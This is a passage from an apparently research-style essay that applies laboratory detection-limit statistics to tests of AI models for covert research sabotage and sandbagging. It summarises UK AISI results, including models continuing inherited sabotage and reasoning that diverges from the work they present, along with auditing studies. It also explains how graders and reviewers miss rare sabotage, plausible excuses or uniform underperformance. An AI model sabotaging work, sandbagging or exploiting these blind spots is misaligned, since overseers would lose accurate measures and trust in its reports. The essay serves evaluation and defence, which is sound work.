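A model that never sabotages gets 50 flags on average. Over *n* independent trials, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution, Binomial(*n*, *f*), with a standard deviation of √(*nf*(1 − *f*)), here about 7. The limit of blank is the 95th percentile of this distribution, which is 62 flags. Because counts are whole numbers, such a model exceeds 62 flags about 4% of the time rather than exactly 5%.

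If the model sabotages at rate *p*, the grader flags an average share of *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*). The limit of detection is the lowest *p* at which 95% of tests produce more than 62 flags. That takes an average of about 76.5 flags, or 0.765% of the runs:

0.005 + *p* × (0.60 − 0.005) = 0.00765

*p* = 0.45%, or about 1 in 220

A model at this limit sabotages about 45 of the 10,000 runs. The grader flags 27 of them, along with 50 runs that contain no sabotage. If the same grader never raised a false alarm, the limit would be 0.05%, or five sabotaged runs. False alarms on one run in 200 therefore make the limit nine times higher.

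There is a quicker approximate method based on the bell curve, which Currie worked out for radioactivity counts. If the test produces *B* false alarms on average, the number of extra flags it needs is about

2.71 + 3.29√*B*

For *B* = 50 this gives 26 extra flags and a limit of 0.44%, very close to the exact answer. ISO's *Capability of detection*, an international standard for counting measurements, uses the same bell-curve approximation and discusses its accuracy. The approximation is worse for small counts. With no false alarms it gives 2.71 extra flags, and NIST notes that Currie later replaced this with the exact value of 3.00, the 3 in the rule of three.

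### The square-root law

As a test gets longer, the number of correctly flagged runs grows in proportion to *n*, while the scatter in the number of false alarms grows only in proportion to √*n*. Real cases therefore stand out eventually, but slowly. The table shows the limit of detection for a grader with 60% sensitivity.

| Task runs | No false alarms | *f* = 1 in 10,000 | *f* = 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
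| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 56 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 890 | 1 in 220 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 780 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The limit falls as 1/*n* when there are no false alarms, but only as 1/√*n* when there are many. In the last column, going from 10,000 runs to a million lowers the limit about elevenfold instead of a hundredfold. Reaching 1 in 2,000 with that grader would take about 630,000 runs, compared with 10,000 if it raised no false alarms.

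Once false alarms are common, the limit is roughly

3.29 × √(*f*/*n*) / (*s* − *f*)

Under this formula, doubling the grader's sensitivity roughly halves the limit, and so does cutting its false-alarm rate to a quarter. Cutting false alarms is often easier, since the evaluator can tell the grader to flag only blatant cases. A stricter grader that caught 40% of sabotage instead of 60%, but flagged only 0.05% of innocent runs, would have a limit of 0.27% in 10,000 runs, compared with 0.45% for the original. Even a program that recognised 10% of sabotage, such as one that searches for a particular log entry, would have a limit of 0.30% if it never raised a false alarm.

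A single flag counts as evidence only if false alarms are extremely rare. The limit of blank is zero only if at least 95% of innocent models finish the test without a flag, which requires *nf* to be below about 0.05. For a test of 10,000 runs, this means the grader can flag at most 1 in 195,000 innocent runs.

### What the evaluator doesn't know about false alarms

Evaluators have to estimate *f* by running the grader on blanks, and a small set of blanks can easily make a grader look better than it is. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a fault detector on 20 fault-free components of a simulated decision system, and it raised no false alarms. They report an upper bound of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate and insist that the result doesn't mean the rate is zero.

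By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no false alarms on *m* blanks knows only that *f* is below about 3/*m*. To show that a single flag would be meaningful in a test of *n* runs, the evaluator would therefore need about 58*n* clean blanks, or more than half a million for 10,000 runs.

When blanks do produce false alarms, the estimate of *f* has an error of its own, and running more trials on the model under test does nothing to reduce it. With unlimited trials, the limit of detection would still be about

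3.29 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the grader with *f* = 0.5% and *s* = 60%, and 10,000 blanks, the limits are as follows.

| Task runs on the model under test | Limit of detection with 10,000 blanks |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.60% |
| 100,000 | 0.41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39% |
| Unlimited | 0.39% |

Currie's working formulas account for the same problem. When a laboratory knows its blank well, the detection limit is 3.29 times the blank's standard deviation. When it has only one blank measurement per sample, the multiplier rises to 4.65, because the blank's scatter affects both the sample measurement and the blank measurement subtracted from it.

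*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar floor when AI models grade answers as correct or incorrect. Its confidence interval combines the error from the graded answers with the error from a smaller set that people have also labelled. With unlimited graded answers, the interval's width depends only on the human-labelled set. In one example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. An interval narrower than ten percentage points then requires about 200 human labels, however many answers the judge grades.

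They also propose labelling a small pilot of about ten examples of each kind before choosing which others to label, because one of the judge's error rates usually contributes more uncertainty than the other. When sabotage is rare, almost every trial is innocent, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from *f*. An evaluator looking for rare sabotage should spend most of the labelling budget on innocent transcripts.

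### Where blanks come from

All of this assumes that the grader raises false alarms as often on the model under test as on the blanks. If the two rates differ, the estimate will be biased, and adding more blanks of the same kind won't fix it. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.5% on the blanks but 0.8% on the new model, whose code is longer and stranger. With *s* at 60%, the evaluator will estimate a sabotage rate of 0.5% for a model that never sabotages. If the false-alarm rate on the new model is 0.2% instead, a real sabotage rate of 0.5% will go unnoticed.

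Runs without sabotage, called blanks, are easiest to get from an older model that the evaluator trusts, since it can repeat the same tasks as many times as needed. But a grader's accuracy can vary greatly with the model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested AI judges on answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Each judge's score was its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 with Qwen's answers and 0.09 with Gemma's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. On mathematics questions, the judges' scores for the two models were much closer.

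Fiedler studied right and wrong answers, and sabotage graders may not vary by the same amount. Still, the result is a good reason to check a grader on transcripts from the model under test before relying on a baseline model.

If the baseline model also sabotages, the evaluation measures only the difference between the two models' rates.

Honest human work avoids this problem, because code that a company's staff wrote before they had AI assistants can't contain sabotage by an AI. But people make different mistakes from models and explain their work differently, so the grader's false-alarm rate on human work may differ too. Zhu and Chang found a large difference of this kind when they set their detector's baseline using data from a medium level of demand and then ran it on 45 batches of fault-free data, 15 each from low, medium and high demand. It raised 15, 0 and 14 alarms respectively. The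 overall rate of 29 out of 45 is misleading, because the detector raised no false alarms on data that resembled its baseline. Armbruster and Pry address a similar mismatch in clinical laboratories by specifying that a blank should be "commutable" with patient specimens, which means that the test responds to it as it would to a real sample.

The closest match is a set of transcripts from the model under test that people have read and cleared. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 20% takes about 25 false alarms, so people would have to read about 5,000 transcripts line by line. They may also miss well-hidden sabotage and leave it among the blanks. If they throw out the transcripts they can't decide about, they probably throw out the ones the grader is most likely to flag, which makes their estimate of *f* too low.

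Each kind of blank fails in a different way, so it makes sense to use more than one. Laboratories already do something similar. For the tuberculosis test in the first section, Akinaga and colleagues took their 120 blank readings from four separate pools of sputum, using two machines and two batches of reagent over three days. An evaluator could calculate a separate limit of blank for each of several baseline models and for human work, then use the highest.

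### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run two rounds of tests for research sabotage, meaning that a model working as a research assistant secretly undermines AI safety research. In both rounds, the grader flagged some runs, and people who reviewed the flags judged them to be mistakes.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the first round, held in 2025, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They told each model that it was an assistant inside an AI company. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls.

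The researchers built scenarios by combining four things:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or simply better at mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

In many scenarios, they told the second model to get the assistant to "sneakily sabotage the task, without the user noticing". A language model then graded each transcript, using notes on what good work looks like in that scenario and how a model might spoil it.

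Souly and colleagues report that the grader flagged a low but non-zero share of runs. They reviewed a subset of these and judged all the runs they reviewed to be false alarms. Usually the model had done something less than ideal but given a reasonable justification for it. Their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood a scenario, though they can't completely rule out sabotage.

Two features of the design affect how much we can conclude from this clean result. The second model could rewind a conversation and try another approach, so a run could have several branches, and a run counted as flagged if the grader flagged any branch. Extra branches give sabotage more chances to appear, but they also raise the share of runs flagged by mistake. For example, if the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of branches, it will wrongly flag about 2.5% of runs with five branches.

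Models could also refuse the work. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the results for the three Claude models, notes that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused certain safety research. A model that openly refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it covertly, so evaluators should leave out those runs when calculating an upper bound for covert sabotage. Souly and colleagues don't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound from their result.

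UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes the second round. This round used 297 distinct scenarios and four Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked through each task without human help. The grader again flagged some runs, and the researchers again read them and attributed the flags to grader errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so nearly all of their runs were real opportunities for sabotage.

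If each scenario counts as one independent trial, 297 clean trials give an upper bound of 1.0% for each model. That figure depends on several assumptions:

- UK AISI's summary gives the number of scenarios but not the number of runs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the same tests without naming the tester, the models ran both with and without written-out reasoning. If every scenario ran both ways, there were at least 594 runs per model and the bound is 0.5%, but only if two runs of the same scenario are independent.
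- The bound assumes that the grader and the reviewers catch all sabotage. If they catch 60%, 1.0% becomes 1.7%.
- Pooling all four models gives 1,188 trials and a bound of 0.25%. That applies only to their average rate, and an average of 0.25% is compatible with one model that sabotages 1% of the time and three that never do.
- Most of the results for Mythos Preview come from an early version of the model, so strictly speaking the bound belongs to that version.

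So the tests are good evidence that the models don't sabotage several percent of such tasks, but weak evidence that they don't sabotage 1 in 1,000. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests could miss a model that compromises research extremely rarely, and warns that the models could often tell the tests from real use. The results also don't cover other kinds of misconduct. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

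### Continuing sabotage that another model began

The second round also included a test that did find sabotage. Another model wrote realistic transcripts of sabotage in progress. The researchers cut these off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own earlier work, then checked whether it exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

| Model | Sabotage it began itself | Continued existing sabotage |
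|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

The figures in the last column give the chance that a model continues sabotage if its history already contains some, so they can't be compared with the 1.0% bound. To turn them into a rate in real use, an evaluator would have to know how often models inherit such a history. If that happens in 1 task in 10,000, a 7% chance of continuing adds 7 cases per million tasks.

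Anthropic also notes that the test isn't a direct proxy for behaviour in deployment, because a model would normally have to begin the sabotage itself. UK AISI suggests that the result might still matter, because companies may hand work from one model to another, and because a model that continues sabotage may also be more likely to begin it in untested situations. The institute considers this link between continuing and beginning sabotage unclear.

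The continuation rate also fell during training, from 12% in an earlier version of Mythos Preview to 7% in a later one. When Mythos Preview did continue, its reasoning did not match the work it presented to users in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. In those cases it might reason about sabotage and then present the work as harmless, which a grader who sees only the finished work could easily miss.

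### Human review of flagged runs

UK AISI's procedure has two stages. A model grades every run, and people then read the runs it flags. If the grader has sensitivity *s*₁ and false-alarm rate *f*₁, and the reviewers confirm a share *s*₂ of its correct flags and *f*₂ of its false ones, then for the whole procedure

*s* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ and *f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂

In the example of 10,000 runs, reviewers read only about 50 transcripts, which takes a day or two. This lowers the limit of detection from 0.45% to 0.05% if they make no mistakes, or to 0.056% if they confirm only 90% of real cases.

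A single confirmed case exceeds the limit of blank only if reviewers wrongly confirm no more than about 1 in 1,000 false flags. Reviewers could plausibly meet this strict standard, because a confirmed case of sabotage would be important enough for several people to reread.

Review also matters in small tests. With 297 runs, 60% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit of blank is 6 flags and the limit of detection is 5%. Perfect review of the flags lowers the limit of detection to 1.7%.

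Reviewing the flagged runs can't find sabotage that the grader missed, so the whole procedure can't be more sensitive than the grader. If a model sabotages 5 of 10,000 runs, a grader with 60% sensitivity flags about 3, and the other 2 stay among more than 9,900 runs that nobody reads. Reading 500 of those runs at random would give only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the 2.

Review changes which grader an evaluator should prefer. Without review, it is better to give up some sensitivity for fewer false alarms, as in the examples above. With review, a more sensitive grader is better even if it raises more false alarms, as long as the reviewers can keep up. Suppose the evaluator loosens the grader so that it catches 80% of sabotage but flags 5% of innocent runs. Without review, the limit for 10,000 runs would rise from 0.45% to 1.0%. With perfect review, it would fall from 0.050%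 to 0.037%, but the reviewers would have to read about 500 transcripts instead of 50.

Reading only some of the flags loses part of this benefit. If reviewers read a random third, a grader with 60% sensitivity has an effective sensitivity of 20%, and the limit rises to 0.15%.

Reviewers can also dismiss real sabotage, which is harder to notice. When nearly every flag is a false alarm, they come to expect false alarms. Souly and colleagues cleared the flagged runs mainly because the poor work had a reasonable justification, but a capable saboteur would try to leave a plausible excuse. They could read the full reasoning of the Claude models, which makes a hidden motive easier to spot, but not GPT-5's. One way to check reviewers is to mix known cases of sabotage in with the flagged runs and count how many they confirm.

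### Estimating the rate

An evaluator who finds more flags than the limit of blank will probably want to know how common the sabotage is. Rearranging the formula for the expected share of flags gives an estimate:

estimated *p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the running example, 80 flags in 10,000 runs give (0.008 − 0.005) / 0.595, or 0.50%. The standard error is 0.15 percentage points if the evaluator knows *f* and *s* exactly, and 0.19 if they estimate *f* from 10,000 blanks. With 40 flags, the formula gives an impossible negative rate, −0.17%. Lee and colleagues, who recommend the correction for AI judges, limit their confidence intervals to the range from 0 to 1.

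When sabotage is rare, evaluators usually measure a grader on a collection with far more of it than they expect in the test, since otherwise they would have almost no positive examples. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportions differ like this, while some newer methods become biased. The correction requires the grader to have the same error rates on the collection and in the test, but Fiedler's biology results show that these rates can differ when the answers come from another model.

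Dividing by *s* − *f* also magnifies any error. When *s* − *f* is 0.6, an error of one percentage point in *f* moves the estimate by about 1.7 points. When it is 0.09, as for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers, the same error moves the estimate by 11 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report *s* − *f* for each model and, if it is low, to treat every estimate with caution instead of looking for a better formula.

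Fiedler found that an alternative called PPI++ was more stable. It starts from a sample of the tested model's own answers that people have labelled, and uses the judge's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. If sabotage is rare, though, a random sample would contain almost no cases of it. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a thousand labelled transcripts would contain half a case on average.

Measuring a rate takes more data than detecting it, even when *f* and *s* are known exactly. Without false alarms, an evaluation has to be large enough to produce an average of three correct flags to detect the rate, and about 25 to measure it with a relative error of 20%. These are the same as the numbers of events needed with a perfect grader.

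False alarms raise both requirements. If a test produces *S* extra flags on top of *B* false alarms, the relative error is about √(*S* + *B*)/*S*. With 50 false alarms, getting the relative error down to 20% requires 50 extra flags instead of 25, and the limit of quantification in 10,000 runs is 0.84%. The next table shows the number of runs needed for a sabotage rate of 1 in 1,000 when the grader has 60% sensitivity.

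| False-alarm rate | Runs needed to detect the rate | Runs needed to measure it to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.5%, known exactly | 160,000 | 390,000 |

Measuring the rate of sabotage takes about eight times as many runs as detecting sabotage when there are no false alarms. False alarms lower this ratio to about two and a half, because most of the runs needed for detection then already go towards distinguishing sabotage from false alarms.

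Errors in *s* matter much more for measuring the rate of sabotage than for deciding whether there is any. That decision compares the number of flags with the limit of blank, which depends only on *f*. The estimated rate is almost inversely proportional to *s*, so if *s* is 20% too high, the estimate will be about 17% too low, however many runs there are. When the true sensitivity is 60%, an estimate of *s* from 17 positive controls has a relative error of about 20%, which is already the total error allowed. With 67 controls the error falls to 10%, and the test then needs about 33 correct flags instead of 25 to keep the total error at 20%.

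## How often an auditor recognises sabotage that is there

A grader that never recognised sabotage would give every model a clean result. The value of a clean result therefore depends on the grader's sensitivity, *s*, the share of sabotaged trials it flags.

Suppose *n* independent trials produce no flags. At a true rate of *p*, each trial produces a correct flag with probability *p* × *s*. The rule of three limits that product to about 3/*n*, which means that

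*p* is below about 3/(*n* × *s*)

If a grader finds no sabotage in 10,000 task runs, the upper bound on the sabotage rate is 0.03% if the grader catches every case, 0.06% if it catches half, and 0.6% if it catches one in twenty. If *s*, the share of sabotage the grader catches, is unknown, it could be close to zero. The result then puts no bound on the rate, and even a model that sabotages every run could pass.

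### Measuring sensitivity with positive controls

To measure *s*, evaluators use positive controls, which are trials with sabotage put in on purpose. They mix the controls with ordinary trials, without telling the grader which are which, and count how many of the controls it flags. If people review the grader's flags, they should review the flagged controls too, because a control they dismiss counts as a miss.

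If the grader flags all *k* controls, the lowest sensitivity compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*k*). The last column of the table combines this uncertainty with the uncertainty from the test itself, setting each limit at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

| Positive controls, all caught | Sensitivity is at least | Upper bound after 10,000 clean runs |
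|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No bound |
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 37% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.053% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.044% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.039% |

The first ten controls help a great deal, but adding another fifty helps very little. After that, matching the controls to the kind of sabotage the model commits matters more than adding to their number. Suppose a grader catches 90% of one kind of sabotage and 5% of another. An even mix of controls would give a sensitivity of 47.5% and an upper bound of 0.063% on the sabotage rate. If the model commits only the second kind, the correct bound is 0.6%, almost ten times higher.

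Evaluators also need to check that their controls show the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with planted behaviours. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. If an evaluator used all 13 as controls and caught only those seven, the measured sensitivity would be 54%, but the six misses might be mostly due to weak controls.

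### Audits of whole research projects

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement so far. A human researcher stood in for a future AI saboteur and worked on ten new research questions, producing 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, 55 of sabotaged projects and 49 of honest ones. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full record of the project, two audits written by an AI model, and permission to use AI agents and rerun experiments. They knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

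Each auditor gave a probability that the project was sabotaged. The number of sabotaged projects caught depends on the threshold above which that probability counts as a flag.

| Probability needed for a flag | Audits of sabotaged projects flagged | Audits of honest projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 (82%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| 54% | 28 of 55 (51%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
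| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
| 90% | 2 of 55 (4%) | 0 of 49 |

A common summary of such a table is the AUROC, the probability that an auditor is more suspicious in a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged project than in a randomly chosen audit of one without sabotage. A perfect auditor would score 1, and one guessing at random would score 0.5 on average. These auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the study doesn't show that they did better than chance.

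Suppose, though, that the figures in the 54% row are exactly right, so *s* is 51% and the false-alarm rate *f* is 31%. If all 100 projects in an evaluation were honest, the auditor would flag about 31 of them, and the limit of blank is 38. The detection formula from the previous section then puts the lowest detectable share of sabotaged projects close to 80%. With 10,000 projects, which would take 15,000 hours to audit, it is still about 8%.

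Even these limits are too optimistic, because they assume the evaluator knows *f*. If the only estimate of *f* comes from 49 audits of honest projects, its standard error is 6.6 percentage points. The limit of detection then stays above 100% however many more projects the evaluator audits, which means that even if every project contained sabotage, the chance of detecting it would be a little under 95%.

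A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 90%, there were no false alarms, but 0 of 49 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.9%, which is higher than the measured sensitivity of 4%, so Shenoy and colleagues decline to extrapolate from that threshold. For the 50% threshold, they calculate that if 1% of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, auditors would correctly flag about 55 projects and wrongly flag about 3,435, so only 1.6% of flags would involve sabotage.

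If an auditor can say what is wrong with a project, somebody else can check it. The sabotaged projects contained 33 planted flaws, and auditors had 155 chances to find one. They fully identified the flaw in 17% of those chances and missed it completely in 74%. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed by every human auditor. Still, in 17 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects (31%), the auditor fully identified at least one of the flaws that the misleading conclusion depended on.

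If checking could eliminate every false alarm, the limit for 100 projects would fall from about 80% to about 10%, even at this lower sensitivity of 31%. Checking probably couldn't do this, because honest research also contains mistakes and poor choices. Confirming a flaw therefore doesn't show that someone put it there deliberately.

The study also raises doubts about human review as a second stage. In the earlier example of 10,000 task runs, perfect review of the flagged runs lowered the limit of detection from 0.45% to 0.05%. Reviewers who confirmed 51% of correct flags and 31% of false ones would instead raise it to about 0.5%, because they would reject about half of the correct flags. Reviewing a short task is probably easier than reviewing weeks of research, but an evaluator would need to measure how much easier.

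Several short audits may work better than one long one. Three separate 30-minute audits found 39% of the major flaws between them, compared with 25% for a single 90-minute audit. The 39% includes every flaw that at least one of the three audits found. In practice, someone would also have to tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

AI auditors did somewhat better than people, even though they couldn't run experiments. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.731. The 95% intervals for their advantage over people both include zero (−0.11 to 0.39 and −0.04 to 0.33). If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for honest and sabotaged projects, an AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 66% at the same false-alarm rate of 31%. The limit of detection would then be about 46% with 100 projects and 4% with 10,000.

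Auditing Sabotage Bench, an earlier benchmark that Gan and colleagues released in April 2026, gave similar results on a narrower task. It contains nine machine-learning codebases based on existing papers, each with an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro with permission to run experiments, had an AUROC of 0.77. People with AI assistance and about two hours per codebase reached 0.68. With only nine codebases, the difference between 0.77 and the later study's 0.74 means very little.

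### An audit that caught every saboteur

Anthropic got a much better result when it audited models instead of individual projects. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared two benign models and three that sabotaged Anthropic's work without being trained to hide it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models, and judged all of them correctly. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

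Each trial here was an audit of a whole model, so there were only three positive controls (saboteurs) and two blanks (benign models). Catching all three saboteurs supports only a sensitivity above 37%, since an audit with 37% sensitivity would catch all three 5% of the time. Flagging neither benign model supports only a false-alarm rate below 78%. An auditor choosing three of the five models at random would pick the right three one time in ten.

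When *n* is the number of transcripts, *s* in 3/(*n* × *s*) must be the chance of recognising sabotage in a single transcript. This audit measured the chance of recognising a saboteur from a large collection of transcripts, so its sensitivity can't be used as *s*.

On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, which is compatible with any sensitivity between 1.7% and 86%. It usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but it left the clearest cases for the other two models out of its overall report, and those models' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A handful of bad transcripts barely changes an average over thousands, so when the behaviour is rare, it makes sense to look at the most suspicious transcripts as well as the average.

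False alarms also affected the results, because the two benign models misbehaved in more general ways than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have identified all three saboteurs without help if it had compared them with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the same agent's detection limit could vary greatly with how well the honest models behave.

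All three saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only does slightly worse work than it could to be much harder to audit. An auditor might have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and they had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

### The smallest drop in score that reveals sandbagging

A single wrong answer can't show that a model is sandbagging, so the evaluator has to compare the model's score on the ordinary test with its score in a condition where it shows its full ability. The detection limit is therefore the smallest drop in score that the evaluator can detect.

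Suppose a model answers *m* questions in each condition, with different questions in each, and gets a share *a* right. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*)

With 500 questions per condition and 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two conditions is 2.9 percentage points. An honest model will show a drop larger than 1.645 × 2.9, or 4.8 points, only 5% of the time. This threshold is the limit of blank. For the measured drop to exceed it 95% of the time, the true drop has to be twice as large, about 9.5 points.

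| Questions in each condition | Smallest detectable drop at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21 points |
| 500 | 9.5 points |
| 2,000 | 4.8 points |
| 10,000 | 2.1 points |

A drop of 9.5 points means the model withholds about one in seven of the correct answers it could give. Detecting a drop of one point would take about 45,000 questions in each condition. A loss that small hardly matters for measuring average ability, but it could matter a great deal if the withheld answers all concern one dangerous skill.

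Asking the same questions in both conditions lowers the limit, because only the questions whose results change add noise. If chance alone changes the result on 10% of questions, the limit with 500 questions falls to about 5 points. Taylor and colleagues used a paired test, McNemar's test, to decide which models counted as sandbaggers in their auditing game. A model's score had to rise by at least 10 points when the red team unlocked its full ability, and the rise had to be statistically significant over 100 questions. A rise of exactly 10 points is significant only if about 20 questions or fewer change result, such as 15 going from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong.

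The auditors in that game didn't have the password that unlocked the models' full ability, so they had to find another way to bring it out. In the first round, without retraining, they classified only one of the five models correctly. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, which underperformed on many tasks, and cleared one of the three benign models. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking challenges, and so missed it.

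The auditors had suspected that model in the first round partly because different prompts raised its score by 8 points. This was a gain of about six of the 78 challenges, which could easily arise by chance if the model attempted each challenge once. They later ran out of time to retrain it on those challenges. Analysis after the game suggested that retraining would have exposed it. In both rounds the auditors caught one sandbagger of two, which is compatible with any sensitivity between 2.5% and 97.5%.

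The retraining that restored the sandbaggers' full performance sometimes raised the scores of benign models as well. This limits how small a gain can be detected as sandbagging, however many questions are used. For example, if benign models gain 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between models, then 500 questions in each condition give a limit of blank of 11 points and a limit of detection of 19. With unlimited questions, the limit of detection would still be 16.

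An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect sandbagging, since the retraining removes it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* still argues that detection matters, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. It adds that retraining may not work for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate, and that outside testers often lack the access they would need.

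### Why uniform underperformance is harder to see

Sometimes the pattern of answers shows that something is wrong, even without a second condition. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a method from human testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. The probability that the model passes a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

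where *a* now measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With *a* = 2, two honest models would have these chances of passing:

| Difficulty of the question | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 88% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 2% |

If the stronger model deliberately fails a few easy questions and answers the rest normally, its results look odd, because it passes difficult questions while failing ones it should pass 98% of the time. But if it lowers its performance on every question, so that its chances of passing match the last column, its answers look exactly like those of an honest weaker model. A test that estimates ability from the same answers can't detect this, because it has no separate measure of the model's ability to compare them with.

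Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 harmful requests. They treated a model's tendency to refuse these requests as its "ability", and the models sandbagged by acting more cautiously than usual because they were told in a prompt that this was an evaluation. The models were therefore hiding unsafe behaviour rather than skill, but the statistical problem is the same. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 models behaving normally.

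| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Most of the 11 uniform cases came from one of the three prompts. With the other two, the method flagged 4 of 21 runs. A 10% false-alarm rate would produce four or more flags about 15% of the time, so those results are very weak evidence that the method detected anything.

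Comparing a model with its own past worked better. A 40-question test, set against an earlier estimate of the same model's ability, flagged 84% of the uniform cases. The two methods together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging. The combination must have a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, since it flags everything the first method flags. It also needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, because a model that has sandbagged on every test since its release would have a consistent record.

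Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that followed a prompt. They warn that these models may be easier to catch than scheming models, which could vary their answers more cleverly.

### Planting misbehaviour at graded rates

A single sensitivity figure doesn't show how rare a behaviour an evaluation can detect. One proposal is to plant the behaviour at several known rates, run the whole evaluation at each, and plot how often it detects the behaviour. The limit of detection is the rate at which the curve reaches 95%. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they deliberately put faults into a program and count how many their tests catch.

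For the grader in the previous section, with 60% sensitivity, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 10,000 task runs, the curve should look like this:

| Planted sabotage rate | Chance of exceeding the limit of blank |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 0.2% | 46% |
| 0.3% | 74% |
| 0.45% | 95% |

An evaluator can calculate this curve from *s* and *f* when the grader judges each transcript separately. Planting sabotage at different rates is more useful when that calculation might be wrong. For example, human reviewers may become less attentive as sabotage gets rarer, and an agent that summarises thousands of transcripts may miss the few that contain it. If either happens, sensitivity falls as the rate falls, and the measured curve will lie below the calculated one.

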